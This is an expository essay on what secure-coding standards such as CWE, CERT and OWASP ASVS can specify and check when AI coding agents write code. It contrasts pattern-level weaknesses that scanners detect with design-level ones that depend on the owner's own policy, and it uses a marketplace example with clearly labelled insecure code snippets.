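# Pattern-level and design-level weaknesses: what secure-coding requirements for AI coding agents can and cannot check

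## Weakness lists, secure coding standards and coding agents

Secure coding means writing software so that people cannot make it do things its owner did not mean to allow. Over the past few decades, programmers have compiled catalogues of recurring mistakes and standards that set out what code must do to avoid them. Both took shape when people wrote nearly all code by hand. AI coding agents now write a good part of it, and a company can give an agent such a standard along with its task. How much this improves security depends on what the standard can specify in advance and what anyone can check afterwards.

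Security people distinguish weaknesses from vulnerabilities. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition in software or hardware that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. A vulnerability is a flaw, resulting from a weakness, that somebody can exploit to do harm. For example, a program that pastes a visitor's text straight into a database command has a weakness. That weakness results in a vulnerability once a shop puts the program on the open internet, where a stranger can use the flaw to read the customer table.

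One definition collected by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls a flaw a vulnerability if someone could use it to violate the system's security policy. MITRE describes that policy as the set of valid behaviours, properties and resources for a product in operation. It notes that the policy is generally implicit in the code or in the programmer's assumptions, so the standard for judging a flaw is often not written down.

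MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, keeps the Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE, a public catalogue of weakness types. Version 5.0, which MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced on 28 October, holds 956 of them. Each has a number and a name, such as CWE-798, "Use of Hard-coded Credentials", the example in MITRE's *New to CWE*. This weakness is a password or key written into the source code, where an administrator cannot change it. An entry describes the mistake, when in development it tends to arise, what an attacker gains from it and how to prevent it, with code samples and cases from real products. A vulnerability in a particular product gets a different identifier, a CVE number, as OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains.

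Some entries are narrow, such as the misuse of a single operator in C, and others are broad, such as "Uncontrolled Resource Consumption". MITRE also ranks the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. According to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities*, SQL injection, the database flaw just described, ranked second in 2025, and missing authorization rose five places to fourth.

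### Standards, and two ways of checking code

A secure coding standard is a list of requirements that code has to meet. The CERT standards, from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, address code at the level of the programming language. Each rule in the C standard has a title, a description, examples of code that breaks it and equivalent code that complies. SEI CERT classifies a guideline as a rule only if breaking it is likely to cause a defect that harms safety, reliability or security, if it does not rely on source code annotations or assumptions, and if conformance can be determined by automated analysis, formal methods (mathematical proof about the program) or manual inspection. Guidelines that don't meet all three conditions become recommendations. SEI CERT's *Introduction* to the C standard states that following the rules is necessary but not sufficient,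 and that a system also needs a safe and secure design.

The Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) covers web applications and works at a higher level. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes it as a basis for testing an application's technical security controls and as a list of requirements for developers. Version 5.0.0 dates from May 2025. arc42's overview, *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)*, lists 17 chapters, on subjects from authentication and cryptography to authorization and business logic. Requirements have numbers such as v5.0.0-6.2.1, so that people can refer to them unambiguously.

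The requirements fall into three cumulative levels. Level 1 holds about a fifth of them, level 2 adds about half, and level 3 adds the rest. arc42 labels the levels basic, standard and advanced, but Eden Yardeni, a member of the ASVS working group, says in the talk *What's New in ASVS v5* (Yardeni, 2026) that they are relative to risk and no longer represent baselines of that sort. According to the same talk, the working group also dropped architectural requirements in version 5 to concentrate on verifiable properties of the application itself.

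A checker can find out whether code meets a requirement by reading the code or running it. Static analysis means reading the code, usually with a tool that parses the source into a searchable structure and looks for constructions that match its rules. Better tools also follow data through the program. In MITRE's breakdown of SQL injection, the code reads an input, checks it badly or not at all, inserts it into a query and sends the query to the database. A tool can trace that path without running the code. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, ran the static analyser Semgrep on the code before and after each change and counted the security findings that the change had introduced.

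Dynamic testing means running the program, feeding it inputs and comparing what happens with what should happen. An ordinary unit test does this for one function, and a web scanner does it by sending hostile requests to a live site. Yardeni gives an example that shows the approach's strength and limits. A service checks one-time login codes and should allow each user five failed guesses. In a test with 50 guesses, it allowed 47. Go's race detector, a tool that watches a running program for simultaneous access to the same data, reported eight conflicts. Yardeni then swapped in a data structure built for simultaneous use. The detector reported no conflicts and the test passed, but the service still read the count, compared it with the limit and wrote it back as separate steps, so two guesses arriving together could both be allowed on the same count. Putting a lock around the whole sequence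 fixed this.

### From task to delivered code

*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) that runs in a loop with access to tools and aims to complete a given goal. A developer starts it with a task in plain language. A surrounding program, called the harness, passes the task to the model with a list of tools for opening and editing files, running commands and running the project's tests. The model responds with a request to use one of them. The harness asks the developer for permission if the settings require it, carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model indicates that the task is complete.

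For a new feature, the agent might search the existing code, edit until the program compiles, and then edit until the tests pass, which it may have written itself. Many agents finish by opening a pull request, a proposed change that other developers can review before it enters the product. According to *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), human developers then usually inspect, refine and merge the change. Before the pull request, some developers approve every action the agent takes, while others set the harness to accept everything and come back at the end.

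Projects can also keep standing instructions in a file, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads at the start of each session. Robbes and colleagues used such files, along with signatures in the change history, to estimate how widely agents had been adopted. In February 2026 they found traces of agents in roughly 22 to 29 percent of 128,018 GitHub projects.

### Why make a standard the default

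People seldom ask a coding agent for secure code when they give it a task. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional engineers about security and then watched 14 of them work on a coding task with an AI tool. The researchers deliberately left security out of the task descriptions. None of the 14 mentioned it in their first prompt, although they had just discussed it in the interview. (One passage of the paper gives the number who left it out as 12.) Only two noticed a security problem that nobody had pointed out. The sample was small, and one participant said he would not have accepted the same result in his actual job.

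Larger studies found a similar pattern, though. In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 of the standing instruction files and classified their contents. They found instructions on testing in 75.9 percent and on security in 14.8 percent. In *WildCode Revisited*, Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied 82,843 ChatGPT conversations containing code, all from 2023 and 2024, before agents were common. These users also rarely asked about the security of the generated code.

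*Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) argues that developers get better results when they name the exact measure, such as hashing passwords with a salt (a random value mixed into each one), but that most developers lack the expertise to supply such details. A standard contains requirements already written by specialists, so a client can put "ASVS 5.0.0, level 2" into a contract or an instruction file without knowing what a salt is. There is some evidence that reusable text of this kind has an effect. In an experiment with 400 generated web applications, described in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), one fixed paragraph of requirements in line with OWASP's guidance cut the reported security findings by about a third.

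Clients were demanding coding standards long before coding agents existed. InformIT's *C Secure Coding Rules* quotes a US defence guide that required the program manager to ensure that developers followed "a set of coding standards". It was hard to check whether they had, partly because analysis tools had no consistent list of errors to diagnose. A client who gives ASVS to an agent faces the same difficulty, and a further one if the application has its own rules.

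### A marketplace built by an agent

Take a company that wants an online marketplace. Its owner has settled who may do what:

- Buyers read their own invoices.
- Sellers read the invoices for their own sales.
- Support staff read an invoice only while a ticket on it is open.
- A refund above 500 euros needs a second person to approve it.

The agent receives a shorter task, which is to build a marketplace with product search, accounts, orders, invoices, refunds and a support desk. The application it delivers sells goods, produces invoices and passes the tests, but it has six defects.

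(a) The product search builds its SQL, the language of database queries, by joining strings.

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM products WHERE name = '" + term + "'")
```

A visitor who types a quotation mark ends the search term early, and the database treats whatever follows as part of the command.

(b) The application hashes passwords with MD5.

```python
user.password_hash = hashlib.md5(password.encode()).hexdigest()
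```

A hash is a scrambled form of a password that nobody can reverse, so sites store it instead of the password. But MD5 is an old hash function that is very fast to compute, so a thief with a copy of the stored hashes can try enormous numbers of guesses until one produces a matching hash.

(c) The invoice page checks that the visitor has logged in, and nothing more.

```python
@login_required
def show_invoice(request, invoice_id):
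    return render(Invoice.get(invoice_id))
```

Any customer can change the number in the address bar and read a stranger's invoice. An engineer observed by Bappy and colleagues caught a similar flaw. The AI tool had written a profile page that took the user's identity from the submitted form rather than from the login session, so anyone could edit any profile.

(d) The checkout accepts negative quantities.

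```python
total += item.price * quantity      # quantity may be -3
```

A basket with a camera at 150 euros and minus three lamps at 40 euros comes to 30 euros.

(e) Support staff can read every invoice, whether or not a ticket is open.

```python
if user.role == "support":
    return invoice
```

At a company that lets its support desk see everything, these two lines would be correct.

(f) The search, invoice and refund services share one database account, which has full rights over every table. Each service works, but anyone who breaks into the search page through defect (a) can then fetch the invoices and the password hashes from defect (b).

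CWE has a number for each of the six. Item (a) comes under CWE-89, which covers special elements in an SQL command. MITRE currently names the entry for (b) "Use of Weak Hash" and the one for (c) "Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key". The others fall under broad entries: "Improper Input Validation" for (d), "Improper Authorization" for (e) and "Improper Isolation or Compartmentalization" for (f). A developer who reads "Improper Authorization", or the narrower entries beneath it, will not learn when a support clerk at this marketplace may open an invoice. Only the marketplace's owner can decide that, so a general standard like ASVS cannot specify it either.

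Can a standard written in advance specify this part of an application's security precisely enough for an agent to implement and a checker to confirm, or can it only leave the problem to a reviewer?

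## Two kinds of weakness, and the cases that fit neither

The marketplace's search page and its support desk failed in different ways. Security people have argued about how to name that difference since about 1999, and they have drawn the line between the two kinds of weakness in several places, so the same defect can be classed as either kind depending on the list.

### Bugs and flaws

The best-known pair of terms, "bug" and "flaw", comes from Gary McGraw, then chief technology officer of the consultancy Cigital. In *How Flawed Is Microsoft?*, a magazine column from March 2006, McGraw defined bugs as defects that people can find by looking at code. A typical example is a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. Flaws are defects in the architecture, and finding them requires thinking about design issues well beyond the code.

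McGraw's example of a flaw was Windows Metafile, an image format from the late 1980s. Microsoft had deliberately allowed these images to contain code that could run while a computer decoded the picture. The feature worked as intended. According to McGraw, nobody had thought through what an attacker could do with it, and attackers used it to install malicious software on victims' machines.

McGraw put the ratio of bugs to flaws at "about half-half" and said he had often discussed the division with Mike Howard, a security specialist at Microsoft. McGraw's later article, *Getting Past the Bug Parade*, attributes the estimate to his own experience and Microsoft's, but neither piece contains a count. The figure also opens the chapter *Architectural Risk Analysis* in his book on software security, and it still appears under the two lists of defects in his 2023 slides, *Avoiding the Top Ten Software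 Security Flaws*.

The ratio also depends on how defects are classified. McGraw's article lists SQL injection among the bugs, but a summary of his book published by SANS, a security training organisation, lists failure to deal with SQL injection among the design flaws. The article describes bugs and flaws as two ends of a spectrum, and a note in the slides reads "dividing things into two piles is never very clean". In a 2011 mailing-list post, McGraw also counted ambiguities and omissions in the specification as flaws. These are rather different from architectural defects, since a program can have a sensible structure and still lack any statement of what it should permit.

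### Three later divisions

In 2021, OWASP added "Insecure Design" to its Top 10 list of the most critical risks to web applications. *A04:2021* (2021) separates insecure design from insecure implementation because the two have different causes and remedies. Programmers can make mistakes in implementing a secure design, but even perfect programming can't fix an insecure one, because nobody created the control that would stop the attack. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a cinema chain takes group bookings of up to fifteen people without a deposit. Even if the booking code works exactly as its programmer intended, an attacker could try to reserve six hundred seats across all the chain's cinemas in a few requests.

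However, OWASP files a mix of weaknesses under this heading. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A06:2025* lists 39 of them for the current edition. "Improper Enforcement of Behavioral Workflow" fits the heading well, but the list also includes "Plaintext Storage of a Password", "Use of Potentially Dangerous Function" and a Java entry about calls to `System.exit()`, which a tool can find by searching for the name. MITRE took the list directly from OWASP and says the two organisations will work on improving it.

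CWE has a field for how a weakness comes about, and each item in the field names a phase of development, such as design or implementation. Until version 5.0, an item could name only one phase. It can now name several, which MITRE calls a more realistic way to model how weaknesses arise. But if one type of mistake can enter at several phases, the field cannot divide the catalogue into two separate groups.

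The newest division comes from Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery or Memorization?*, the paper that introduces AnonVul, a set of 132 real vulnerabilities for testing AI agents (the best of which found its target in 23 percent of attempts). They sort vulnerabilities into three tiers by how specific to the application the broken rule is:

- At the lowest tier, the rule concerns the language runtime, meaning memory and threads.
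- At the middle tier, it concerns components that many applications share, such as databases, file systems and command shells. SQL injection belongs here.
- At the top tier, it is the application's own policy on users, resources and workflows. Yang and colleagues call these business-logic vulnerabilities, and AnonVul contains only this tier.

### When, how much, and by whose rule

These schemes classify weaknesses by three different criteria. OWASP's distinction and CWE's phases are mostly based on when somebody made the mistake. McGraw's distinction is mostly based on how much one has to look at to see it. Yang and colleagues classify a weakness by whether it is a mistake because of a rule that holds almost everywhere or because of a decision about this one application.

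The questions are easy to mix up because they often have the same answer, but the answers can differ in small cases. Suppose the marketplace's owner tells the programmer about the 500-euro limit on refunds, and the programmer types one zero too many.

```python
if refund.amount > 5000:
    require_second_approval(refund)
```

This is a typing error made during implementation and confined to a single line, so it is clearly a bug by both timing and amount of code. Yet someone who has only the code cannot tell that it is wrong, because another company might well set its limit at 5,000.

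Suppose a team's design document says the site will store passwords as plain text so that support staff can read them out to customers who forget them. The team made this mistake before writing any code, but a reviewer who knows nothing about the business can still reject it. Similarly, a search term might pass through a dozen files before it reaches the database command. Tracing it takes more work than reading one line, but a reviewer can still judge whether the code is safe without knowing the business.

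The timing of a mistake is even less useful as a guide when a coding agent builds the application. The agent may decide the structure and write the code in the same session, with no separate design stage to inspect.

The source of the rule therefore matters most for checking. A requirement is checkable if two competent checkers who apply a stated procedure to stated evidence would reach the same verdict. Checkers who have only the refund code must guess the right limit, but they will agree once they also have the owner's sentence about 500 euros. That sentence is part of the intended policy, which is the owner's decision about who may do what, under which conditions and within which limits.

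A *pattern-level weakness* is one that a checker can recognise from a construction in the code, using a rule that holds for nearly all applications. A *design-level weakness* is one that a checker can judge only by considering what the particular application is meant to allow or how it is structured overall.

A weakness can be "design-level" whichever phase of development it arose in, so the extra zero in the refund limit counts. A "construction" may span many files. "Nearly all" allows for exceptions such as a database console, whose purpose is to run whatever SQL the user types. The definition excludes rules that hold only for one company's software. Cigital wrote custom scanning rules for its customers, and McGraw noted that some of these rules found defects that looked as much like flaws as like bugs. Such a rule can encode a decision that someone at the company first had to supply.

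### Faults in the structure

The words "or against its overall structure" cover insecure architecture, which fits the scheme less neatly. Some structural choices are wrong for almost any application, whatever its owner wants. One example is an online shop that checks prices only in the customer's browser, since customers can change what their browsers send. Another, from OWASP's page, is a site that lets people recover an account by answering personal questions. More than one person may know the answers, so they do not prove identity.

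General rules can cover such faults, but a checker needs information about how the parts fit together, which a single piece of code rarely provides. McGraw's slides include a rule from IriusRisk, a threat-modelling company whose technical advisory board he chairs. The rule raises an alarm if personal data travels over HTTP, the unencrypted web protocol, in a part of the system exposed to the internet. It is as general as a rule against SQL injection, but it checks a diagram of the system, so somebody has to draw the diagram and label the data correctly.

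A standard can therefore specify more in advance about architecture than about who may read an invoice. For instance, it can require each service to have only the database rights it needs, even though the standard's writers know nothing about the services.

### Sorting the marketplace's six defects

| Defect | What a checker needs in order to judge it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| (a) SQL built by joining strings | The code | Pattern-level |
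| (b) MD5 for passwords | The code | Pattern-level |
| (c) Invoice page that checks only for a login | Who may read an invoice | Design-level |
| (d) Negative quantities | Whether a line in the basket may be negative | Design-level |
| (e) Support staff can read every invoice | When support staff may read one | Design-level |
| (f) One database account for all services | Which services exist and what each needs | Design-level, by structure |

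Hardly any shop wants strangers to read each other's invoices, so one could object that nobody needs to ask the owner about (c). The page that shows a product to logged-in customers complicates this objection.

```python
@login_required
def show_product(request, product_id):
    return render(Product.get(product_id))
```

This code is the same as the invoice page's except for the names, and here it is correct. A reviewer who objects to one and passes the other is relying on what people generally expect of invoices and products. Those expectations will usually be right, though a public body that publishes its invoices would be an exception. The same goes for (d). Most shops would reject a negative quantity at the checkout, but some tills use one to record a returned item.

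Design-level weaknesses differ in how well convention can replace the owner's answer. An agent that has learned what shops normally do might get (c) and (d) right without instructions. It could get (e) right only by luck or by asking, because it can't learn from other shops that this owner requires an open ticket.

### Hard cases

Finding suspicious code and deciding whether it is wrong can require different information. In cases that don't fit either definition well, a general rule is often enough to find the code but not to decide whether it is wrong.

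**MD5 for a password and for a cache key.** A cache stores finished copies of pages so that the server doesn't have to rebuild them. Each copy needs a short label, and programmers sometimes use a hash of the page's address.

```python
user.password_hash = hashlib.md5(password.encode()).hexdigest()
cache_key = hashlib.md5(page_url.encode()).hexdigest()
```

MD5's speed helps a thief guess passwords, but it does no harm when the server is only labelling pages with public addresses. A ban on all uses of MD5 would catch both lines, while a ban on MD5 for passwords would catch only the first. The narrower ban holds for nearly every application, so defect (b) remains pattern-level. The checker still has to work out that the value is a password, which may be difficult if the variable is called `x`. But it can usually do so from the rest of the code, without knowing what the owner wants, because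 the answer depends only on what the program does.

Suppose sellers can enter the web address of a product photo, and the marketplace's server fetches the picture. A malicious seller could enter the address of an administration page inside the company's network, which the server can reach and the seller cannot. This is server-side request forgery, or SSRF. It has a recognisable pattern, in which an address from a visitor reaches a function that sends a request, so a tool can look for it much as it looks for SQL injection.

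SQL injection and SSRF differ in how they are repaired. Passing the search term to the database separately from the command prevents SQL injection in practically every application. With SSRF, fetching an address that the seller supplied is the feature itself, so the code needs a list of permitted destinations, and somebody has to decide whether that means any public website or only two particular image hosts. A general rule can detect that there is no restriction at all, but whether a restriction is the right one is a design-level question. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) moved SSRF from its own category into broken access control, which fits the design-level half of the problem.

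**Missing and incorrect authorization.** CWE has separate entries for missing authorization (CWE-862) and incorrect authorization (CWE-863). Yang and colleagues describe an example of incorrect authorization in Graylog, an application for managing logs. Users with the Reader role were allowed to create access tokens, which programs use in place of a password, but only for their own accounts. Graylog checked whether the requester had permission to create tokens, but not whether that permission covered the account named in the request as the token's owner. A Reader could therefore create a token for an administrator and act with the administrator's powers. The permission check ran, and the server sent the same response as it did to a legitimate request, so only the mismatch between the requester and the token's owner showed that anything was wrong.

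A missing check is more like a pattern in that a tool can list every page without one, but some of those pages, such as the marketplace's product search, should not have one. If the owner lists the pages that are open to everyone and requires a check on all the others, a tool can find the pages that lack a required check. This test establishes *presence*, that a control exists, but not *adequacy*, that it enforces the right rule everywhere it should, so Graylog's token check would have passed.

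**A race for limited stock.** One camera is left, and two customers press "buy" at the same moment.

```python
if product.stock >= quantity:
    product.stock -= quantity
    product.save()
```

This code has the same fault as the login-attempt counter in Yardeni's talk, so the shop can sell the same camera twice. McGraw's slides list race conditions among the bugs, whereas OWASP includes them under insecure design, and both classifications have some merit. A checker can search any program for code that reads a value, tests it and writes it back without a lock. How much the missing lock matters depends on how strict the stock limit is. An antiques dealer cannot sell one clock twice, but a shop that reorders from a wholesaler every evening may be happy to take both orders, and airlines overbook on purpose. Because the owner decides whether stock may fall below zero, overselling is a design-level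 weakness, even though the unprotected sequence is a pattern that a tool may be able to locate.

### What the rankings count

It is unclear from published rankings which kind is more common. OWASP's 2025 Top 10 ranks broken access control first, injection fifth and insecure design sixth. Injection and insecure design have each dropped two places since 2021. Two pattern-level weaknesses, cross-site scripting (which makes a site run an attacker's script in another visitor's browser) and SQL injection, top the CWE programme's newest list, MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). Missing authorization is fourth, incorrect authorization 17th and the broader "Improper Access Control" 19th. The entry that matches the marketplace's invoice page, "Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key", is 24th, up from 30th.

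Neither list measures how often a weakness occurs in code. OWASP asked testing companies how many applications they had tested and how many of those they had found to contain each weakness at least once, so an application with 4,000 instances counts the same as one with four. OWASP also considers how easily attackers can exploit a weakness and how much damage results, so a higher rank doesn't necessarily mean a weakness is more common. Cryptographic failures rank fourth, although on average they turned up in 3.80 percent of the tested applications, slightly more than the 3.73 percent for broken access control, which ranks higher.

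OWASP fills two of the ten places in its Top 10 with categories that practitioners chose in a survey, because it considers its data incomplete. It explains that the results are largely limited to what the industry can test for automatically. That limit probably lowers the ranking of design-level weaknesses, which makes it more striking that broken access control ranks first. But the category combines 40 CWE entries, and the ranking does not separate the cases that needed knowledge of the owner's policy from those that didn't.

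MITRE starts from vulnerabilities that somebody has found and published. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) describes a set of 39,080 CVE records from June 2024 to June 2025. The score for a weakness is

score = 100 × F × S

where F depends on the number of records that name the weakness and S on their average severity. MITRE rescales both to run from 0 to 1, with the lowest value in the data at 0 and the highest at 1. A weakness that people rarely discover will score low however serious it is. Defects in a company's own website are also likely to be undercounted. If the marketplace's developers discovered that support staff could read every invoice, they would probably fix it without publishing a CVE record.

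The rankings also depend on how MITRE assigns records to entries. In earlier years it converted every record to a simplified set of 130 weaknesses, but it stopped in 2025. "Improper Privilege Management" had 219 records under the new method. MITRE (2025) calculates that it would have had 633 if records assigned to the narrower entries beneath it had been included, probably enough to keep it in the Top 25. The change in counting may therefore partly explain why missing authorization rose from ninth to fourth.

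Even a perfect count by CWE number would not give the proportion of pattern-level to design-level weaknesses. The 132 business-logic vulnerabilities in AnonVul carry 36 different CWE labels, and Yang and colleagues chose them because they depend on the application's own rules, whatever their label. McGraw's half-and-half split is not this proportion either, since his flaws include misuse of cryptography, some of which, like using MD5 for passwords, is pattern-level. To measure the proportion, researchers would need a sample of applications whose owners had written down who may do what, and reviewers who had compared all of the code with those rules.

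## What a scanner decides, and what it must be told

A scanner should be able to find the marketplace's SQL injection (a) and its MD5 password hashes (b) without the owner's help. The two defects need different kinds of rule, but each rule's author has already decided what counts as wrong. Nobody has done that for the invoice page (c), so the same tools are much less useful there.

### Following a search term to the database

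Scanners usually find SQL injection by taint analysis, which follows untrusted data through a program. As *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review* (2026) explains, the data starts at a source, such as a web form, and may end at a sink, an operation that can be dangerous if given the wrong data. A sanitiser is a step between the two that makes the data safe. The scanner reports a vulnerability if a path from source to sink has no sanitiser.

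With a few surrounding lines, defect (a) might look like this:

```python
def search(request):
    term = request.GET["q"]
    term = term.strip()
    sql = "SELECT * FROM products WHERE name = '" + term + "'"
    return render(db.execute(sql))
```

The rule's author has listed `request.GET` as a source because it holds whatever the visitor typed, so the tool marks `term` as tainted. The mark then spreads, which is called propagation. `strip()` only removes spaces from both ends, so its result is tainted too, and so is the string `sql`, which includes that result. `sql` then reaches `db.execute`, which is listed as a sink. `strip()` is not listed as a sanitiser, because it leaves quotation marks in place, so the tool reports the whole path.

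The usual repair passes the term to the database separately.

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM products WHERE name = ?", [term])
```

The term is still tainted, but the tool now reports nothing because the rule treats only the first argument of `db.execute` as a sink. This result is correct because the database handles the second argument as a value to compare with product names, whatever characters it contains.

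Other injection-like weaknesses work the same way. *Security of LLM-generated Code* tested several language models by asking for a web page that opens an image named in the URL. Google's Gemini wrote code that passed the name straight to the function that opens files. CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, flagged this code because a visitor could request `../../etc/passwd` and get a system file. IBM's watsonx used a library function that rejects paths outside a given folder, and CodeQL did not flag that version for this weakness.

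The policy in the SQL rule is that a visitor's text must never change the structure of a query. MITRE named the weakness after this policy for some months in 2009, when *CWE-89* was titled "Failure to Preserve SQL Query Structure". The marketplace's owner never had to state the policy, because practically every owner wants it. Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026) point out in *ABSENTIA* that an author can therefore write the rule once for a programming language and its libraries, by naming the sources and the sinks.

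### A rule against MD5

Defect (b) needs no tracing. Semgrep can find it by comparing the code with a template, which can contain placeholders and conditions on names. A rule for (b) might look roughly like this:

```yaml
patterns:
  - pattern: $TARGET = hashlib.md5(...).hexdigest()
  - metavariable-regex:
      metavariable: $TARGET
      regex: .*password.*
```

The first pattern matches any line that computes an MD5 hash and stores it in a variable. The second keeps only those where the variable's name contains "password". Together they match `user.password_hash` but not the harmless `cache_key` from the previous section.

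The policy is that nobody should hash passwords with a function as fast as MD5. The template only approximates this policy because it checks the variable's name, not what the variable holds. The rule would miss the defect if the agent had named the variable `x`, and would raise a false alarm on `password_page_cache_key`. A taint rule with the password field as its source and MD5 as its sink would be more reliable, but someone would have to specify which fields hold passwords. Someone must also keep the list of weak functions up to date. None of this requires a decision from the marketplace's owner.

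### The same tools on the invoice page

The invoice page also takes a value from the visitor and uses it to query the database.

```python
@login_required
def show_invoice(request, invoice_id):
    return render(Invoice.get(invoice_id))
```

A taint rule marks `invoice_id` as tainted and follows it into `Invoice.get`. If that function passes the number to the database separately from the query text, as most libraries do, the visitor cannot alter the query. The tool therefore reports nothing, even though the query fetches someone else's invoice.

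In one example from MITRE's catalogue, fixing an injection flaw can leave an authorization flaw in place. A program reads a message number from a cookie and inserts it directly into a query. Converting the cookie's value to an integer prevents the injection, but MITRE adds that the code might also need an access check if users have separate message boxes. MITRE's *CWE-862*, the entry for missing authorization, has a similar example, in which a function looks up employee records with a properly prepared query but never checks whether the user is authorized to see them.

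A different rule can get further with (c). Its author lists the functions that perform authorization, and the tool searches for pages that fetch a record without calling one of them. The result might read:

```
show_invoice: reads an Invoice by an identifier from the request.
No call to a known authorization function on this path.
```

This is true and useful, but the tool would report the same about `show_product`, which is correct as it stands. The result also depends on the list of guards. A scanner's built-in rules cover the usual guards of popular frameworks, and if they include `@login_required`, the invoice page passes. If the marketplace has its own function, such as `require_invoice_access()`, somebody has to add it to the list. The check may also be elsewhere, for instance in code that runs before every page, so the tool has to examine the whole application before it can conclude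 that a check is missing.

A scanner can also make the opposite mistake and accept a protection that is present in the code but never used. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* reports a test by DryRun Security, a company that sells a competing kind of analyser. Three coding agents built two applications each. Every codebase contained a component to limit the rate of requests, but no agent had connected it to the application. A tool that only searched for such a component would have found one each time.

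To report that (c) is wrong, the tool needs a rule about invoices. Duarte and colleagues write such a rule as a relation, permitted(*u*, *r*), which holds if user *u* may act on resource *r*. For reading an invoice at the marketplace, the owner's three sentences become:

permitted(*u*, *r*) = *u* is the buyer on *r*, or *u* is the seller on *r*, or (*u* works in support and a ticket on *r* is open)

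With this relation and a mapping from "buyer", "seller" and "ticket" to the database, a tool could search for any path on which the page returns an invoice to someone the relation doesn't include. `show_invoice` fails because it lets any logged-in customer through. The support code in (e) also fails because it never checks the ticket.

Researchers have tried several ways to supply the relation. According to *Rethinking Broken Object Level Authorization Attacks Under Zero Trust Principle* (2025), the tool CanCheck requires developers to write the rules themselves. MACE works out who owns a record from the statements that insert records into the database, while MOCGuard and BolaRay use the relationships between database tables. If the invoice table has a `buyer_id` column, these methods might well catch (c). But a tool that allowed only one owner per record would also flag a seller who opens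 the invoice for their own sale. An owner column also wouldn't show that support staff need an open ticket.

*AuthProbe* (2026) tests the running application and infers ownership from the application's own lists. If a user sees a record in a list, the test assumes they are entitled to read it. That would work for the marketplace's customers if their invoice lists are correct. But if the support desk's list shows every invoice, the test would accept defect (e) as the policy.

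### False alarms and misses

Even with SQL injection, where the policy is settled, a scanner makes mistakes in both directions. MITRE names the typical cause of each. A tool may fail to recognise that the program has already validated the input, which produces a false alarm. Suppose customers can sort the marketplace's products:

```python
if column in ("name", "price", "rating"):
    sql = "SELECT * FROM products ORDER BY " + column
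```

This joins a visitor's text into a query, but a comparison lets only three harmless words through. A tool that does not treat that comparison as a sanitiser will report the code anyway. A tool may also miss real injection flaws when the SQL command runs inside a custom function or an outside library that is not on its list of sinks.

Rule authors can trade one error for the other. Duarte and colleagues ran several tools on the injection cases of the OWASP Benchmark, a synthetic test suite that labels each case as vulnerable or safe. They scored the tools by

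J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

so a tool that flags everything scores 0, as does one that flags nothing. On the Java cases CodeQL scored 0.49, the best result. It flagged practically all the vulnerable cases but also 51 percent of the safe ones. IRIS, which adds a language model to filter CodeQL's warnings, cut false alarms to 20 percent and found 64 percent of the vulnerable cases. RepoAudit, another tool with a model in it, had 4 percent false alarms and found 23 percent. On the Python cases CodeQL's score dropped to about 0.18, so the quality of the ready-made rules depends a good deal on the language.

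Some weaknesses have a general definition but no code pattern that is easy to match. An integer overflow in a length calculation is one example. No owner wants one, so identifying it as a fault doesn't depend on a business decision. *Broken by Default* (2026) examined code written by AI models with Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of mathematical conditions. It reports 90 cases in which Z3 proved that values exist that trigger a fault. All the static tools together caught two of them, and in both cases Semgrep had flagged an unsafe text-copying function in the same code, not the actual fault, which was an integer overflow in calculating a length. CodeQL caught none, because its overflow queries need a visible path from a source or a known unsafe pattern, and these programs contained neither in a form that the queries matched.

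A scanner can also miss a weakness because nobody has written a rule for it. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) surveyed 246 static security analysers and found that together they can detect 161 CWE types. The catalogue has more than 900, though some of those concern hardware. In *SAGA* (2026), some of the misses in the first experiment may have come from missing rules rather than defects in the analysis, so the researchers wrote custom rules for four rival tools to make the comparison fairer.

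### What MITRE expects of automated detection

Many entries in MITRE's CWE list detection methods. The ratings for these methods are mostly much higher in the entry for SQL injection than in *CWE-862* and *CWE-863*.

| Method | SQL injection (CWE-89) | Missing authorization (CWE-862) | Incorrect authorization (CWE-863) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated static analysis, general entry | "can often be detected" | Limited | Limited |
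| Automated analysis of source code | High | Partial | Partial, with a tool configured for the context |
| Manual review of source code | High | Partial | Partial |
| Review of the architecture or design | High | High | High |

The explanations are more useful than the ratings. For missing authorization, MITRE warns that a tool that reports absent checks may raise false alarms, because some functions are meant for everyone. Automated testing of the running program may find many or all of the pages that lack a check, but a person has to determine whether that violates the business logic. For incorrect authorization, MITRE notes that a tool customised to recognise an application's own scheme still might be unable to verify that the scheme works correctly.

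The lower three rows come from a 2014 survey of detection techniques, which predates today's tools and gives ratings rather than measured rates. Recent measurements support the low expectations for authorization, but they show scanners doing worse on other weaknesses than the ratings suggest.

### Detection rates on real vulnerabilities

Duarte and colleagues collected 30 published access-control vulnerabilities from 25 open-source web applications, all disclosed in 2025 or later. Half were like the invoice page, in which the visitor supplies the identifier of someone else's record, and ten were missing authorization. CodeQL and Semgrep, with their standard security rules, found none of the 30. Semgrep produced 6,398 warnings, but only 66 concerned the right file or page, and none of those described the actual flaw. A language model made that judgment, and a security researcher who repeated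 85 of its decisions agreed with 81. The team's system, which has a language model examine the application page by page, found 19 of the 30.

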